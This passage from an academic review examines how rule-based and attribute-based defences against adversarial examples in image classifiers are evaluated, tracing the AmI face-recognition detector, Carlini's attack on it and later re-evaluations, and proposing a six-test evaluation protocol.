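None of the thirteen defences uses human-readable rules, but several have a similar structure to rule-based ones. One gives each class a code and corrects errors in it, much as a sign's attributes identify its class. This defence also applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out in theory but made the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that removed this step defeated the defence. Others combine several networks, as KEMLP does, or reject unusual inputs.

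Tramèr and colleagues also explain why surviving attacks transferred from a substitute network is weak evidence of robustness. Two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations if they were trained from different random weights. Even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 45% accuracy, for example. The auxiliary models in KEMLP's main tests faced only transferred attacks.

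### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has made the simplest mistakes easier to avoid, but stronger attacks are possible. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a larger pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. They tested these ensembles on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. Against ℓ2 perturbations, an ensemble with 4,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13.

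This method also gives accuracy at every budget instead of just one. But Scionis and colleagues compare the attack only with the best attacks in their own pool, so an attack outside the pool could lower accuracy further.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* notes that researchers have often assumed that systems combining neural networks with logic are robust by design, and have done little to test this. It compares one such system, DeepProbLog, with ordinary networks on four reasoning tasks. DeepProbLog resisted planted triggers better on average, but its advantage depended heavily on how strict the rules were. Averaging over targets can also overstate robustness to both planted triggers and test-time attacks, because an attacker can choose a target that the rules allow.

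Defences that withstand adaptive attacks also have limits. Besides reducing clean accuracy, adversarial training scales poorly with model size and does not protect against other kinds of perturbation, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Randomized smoothing gives provable robustness, but typically only to perturbations smaller than the ones people fail to notice. A rule could therefore also be useful by improving protection against unfamiliar attacks, but a study claiming this benefit has to test for it directly.

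### AmI, a detector based on facial attributes

The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on the attack and the settings, as the history of the detector AmI shows. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* to protect face recognition. They reasoned that a network should recognise a face by features such as its eyes, nose and mouth, so an input is probably adversarial if the answer depends on something else.

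AmI first identifies the neurons that respond to each facial feature. For the nose, a program pastes other people's noses onto one face and records which neurons change by more than the median for their layer. It then pastes the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change by no more than the median. Neurons on both lists are candidate "witnesses" for the nose, and a majority vote across ten faces is enough to select the final ones. In VGG-Face, the face recognition network used in the experiments, each feature has fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer.

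AmI then makes an altered copy of the network, without retraining it. In the copy, a witness neuron with activation $v$ gets the new value

$$v' = \Big(\epsilon + 1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)\,v ,\qquad \epsilon = 1.15,\quad \beta = 60 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a strengthening factor, not a perturbation budget, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses in the layer, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the amplification grows. The copy weakens other neurons whose activations exceed the witnesses' average. It also trims the edges of some of their activation maps and stretches the trimmed maps back to full size. Both networks classify each face, and AmI rejects the input if they disagree.

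Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 adversarial examples for each. They report that AmI detected 94% of the examples and raised false alarms on 9.91% of ordinary faces. On 1,000 faces from another dataset, the false-alarm rate was 8.97%. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that simplifies an image's colours and smooths it, detected 55% and had a false-alarm rate of 23.32%.

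The ablations give some reason to doubt that the attacks were detected because of the facial attributes. The table averages the published detection rates over all the attack settings.

| Version of AmI | Average detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94% | 9.91% |
| Only weakens other neurons | 89% | 7.87% |
| Only strengthens witnesses | 58% | 2.33% |
| Complete, but without the nose witnesses | 93% | 27.41% |

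Weakening the other neurons accounts for most of the detection. Leaving out the nose barely affects detection but nearly triples the false alarms. Adversarial examples from standard attacks may be so fragile that almost any distortion of the network changes its answer, while the witnesses may mainly keep the answer stable for ordinary faces. Tao and colleagues could have tested this by replacing the witnesses with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, but their ablations include no such control.

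### Carlini's attack and the replies

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. He notes that the AmI paper gives no threat model. Its authors told him privately that they meant the ℓ∞ budget to be 0.01, about a third of the usual budget.

His attack generates each adversarial example without using AmI. It picks a wrong identity at random and makes the original network highly confident in it. If the altered network gives the same wrong answer, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, it starts again with another identity. Every attack eventually succeeded, with a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate was 0%, lower than its false-alarm rate on ordinary faces.

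The 94% and the 0% don't contradict each other. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of passing, a median of 25 attempts means that

$$(1-p)^{25} = \tfrac12, \qquad p \approx 2.7\% .$$

AmI would then catch about 97% of single attempts. An attacker without a copy of both networks, locked out after five attempts, would succeed only about 13% of the time, but one with a copy can test images privately and submit only one that passes. Carlini claims white-box success for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong identity will do. He did not test whether an attacker can impersonate a particular person, which may matter more for unlocking a phone. He also expects an attack aimed at both networks to need much less effort.

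Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, repeated both sets of experiments. With the default $\beta=60$, they reproduced Carlini's 0% but not AmI's original detection rates. For one kind of patch attack they got 19% instead of 97%. They could match the published figures only by choosing $\beta$ separately for each attack: 8 for patches, between 16.5 and 19 for adversarial glasses, 12 for FGSM and 14 for the basic iterative method. Someone running the detector doesn't know which attack is coming, so these detection rates don't describe any single detector.

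When they set $\beta$ to 5, AmI flagged all the examples that had passed at $\beta=60$. They conclude that AmI is still effective against Carlini's attack. This doesn't follow, because they made those examples to evade the detector with $\beta=60$. A white-box attacker would search for new examples against the detector with $\beta=5$.

A smaller $\beta$ also alters the network more. For a witness neuron three standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.20 at $\beta=60$, 1.46 at $\beta=8$ and 1.60 at $\beta=5$. The original and altered networks should then disagree more often on all faces, including ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues criticise Carlini for ignoring false alarms, but they don't give false-alarm rates for their own settings either.

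Ma and Ye (2025) supply the missing counts in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. Despite its title, the paper re-evaluates AmI again and does not propose an improved version. Ma and Ye used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 attacked images and counted how often AmI flagged them.

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the results | 4,264 | 6,705 |
| Images that fooled the original network | 13 | 1,320 |
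| Share of these that AmI flagged | 10 of 13 | All |
| Images that the original network classified correctly | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Share of these that AmI flagged | 0.2% | 91.9% |

At $\beta=5$, AmI detects every successful attack, but it also flags 92% of the harmless images from failed attacks. Rejecting every face would give the same detection rate. The false-alarm rate on untouched photographs may be different.

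The counts for $\beta=60$ look much better, but they include only 13 successful attacks, and Carlini's attacker needs only the ones that get past AmI. Ma and Ye also don't explain why so many more images fooled the original network in the second run, since $\beta$ doesn't affect that network. In small tests, the results also varied with the operating system and the software framework. Ma and Ye now conclude that this sensitivity limits AmI's practical use.

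False alarms would be a problem even at the rate Tao and colleagues reported. If one face in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 94% of adversarial faces and has a 9.91% false alarm rate flags about 105 ordinary faces for each attack it catches.

Carlini's result therefore still holds for the setting he tested. The re-evaluations show that the original detection rates depended on tuning, and the only setting reported to give complete detection rejects almost everything. No published setting has both a low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate against an attacker who searches for images that pass. AmI's failure shows why detection rates against standard attacks are not enough, though it does not prove that every attribute-based detector must fail.

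### A test protocol for rule-based defences

To show that a rule itself makes a classifier more robust, a study would need six tests:

1. **An adversarially trained baseline.** It should have the same architecture, data, number of attack steps and amount of tuning as the defence. Its clean accuracy should also be plausible, which would have exposed NeuroShield's failed PGD baselines.
2. **An ablation without the rule.** The comparison network should keep everything else, including attribute labels, auxiliary models and other penalties. Otherwise the rule gets credit for extra data or extra networks.
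3. **A scrambled rule.** For traffic signs, each class could receive the attribute list of another class, so that a stop sign counts as round and blue. If the gain remains, it does not come from what the rule says about signs.
4. **AutoAttack at several budgets.** One of them should be large enough to bring accuracy down to zero, as a check that the attack works.
5. **An attack on the rule itself.** It should be white-box, include every component that can change the outcome, and run on the finished defence instead of reusing images made for another network.
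6. **A gradient-free attack on the complete defence.** AutoAttack includes one, but its usual version needs the scores of a single classifier. For a system that can also reject inputs, the attack has to treat rejection as a failure.

An image should count as robust only if all the attacks fail on it. If $A$ is the accuracy measured in this way, the gain over a baseline with adversarial training (AT) splits into two parts:

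$$A_{\text{rule}} - A_{\text{AT}} = \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{AT}}\big)}_{\text{extra penalties, labels or models}} + \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{rule}} - A_{\text{scrambled}}\big)}_{\text{content of the rule}} .$$

Only the second part supports the claim that human knowledge about evidence makes the network more robust. An evaluation of a defence that can refuse inputs has to include clean accuracy and false alarms alongside $A$.

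The table shows which tests the main studies ran, with AutoAttack and other gradient-free attacks combined in one column. A dash means the study's main results include no such test, and "not needed" means the rule acts only during training.

| Study | Adversarially trained baseline | Ablation without the rule | Scrambled or wrong rule | AutoAttack or gradient-free attack | Attack on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
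| Ross and Doshi-Velez | FGSM only | Yes | Not applicable, the penalty covers all pixels | – | Not needed |
| Noack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Shuffled maps | – | Not needed |
| Ganz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | AutoAttack | Not needed |
| Chen and colleagues | Variants, but not standard PGD training | Partly, heatmap terms remain | – | – | Not needed |
| Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues | FGSM worked, PGD failed | Partly, attribute labels also removed | – | – | – |
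| Dankworth and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Reversed rule | – | On the original networks |
| Melacci and colleagues | – | Yes | Some wrong rules | Attacks from AutoAttack | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Compared sets of rules | – | – | – |
| Gürel and colleagues | Yes | Partly, auxiliary models also removed | – | – | Substitute network only |
| Tao and colleagues | – | Parts of the detector | – | – | – |

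No study includes every test that applies to it. Among the methods that act during training, Ganz and colleagues come closest, omitting only the test with a scrambled target. Among the checks on finished predictions, Melacci and colleagues have the most complete evaluation, but they mainly compare their method with another rejection method rather than with adversarial training. Most of the missing tests would take little compute. Testing NeuroShield with a scrambled attribute dictionary, for example, would take one more training run of ten epochs.
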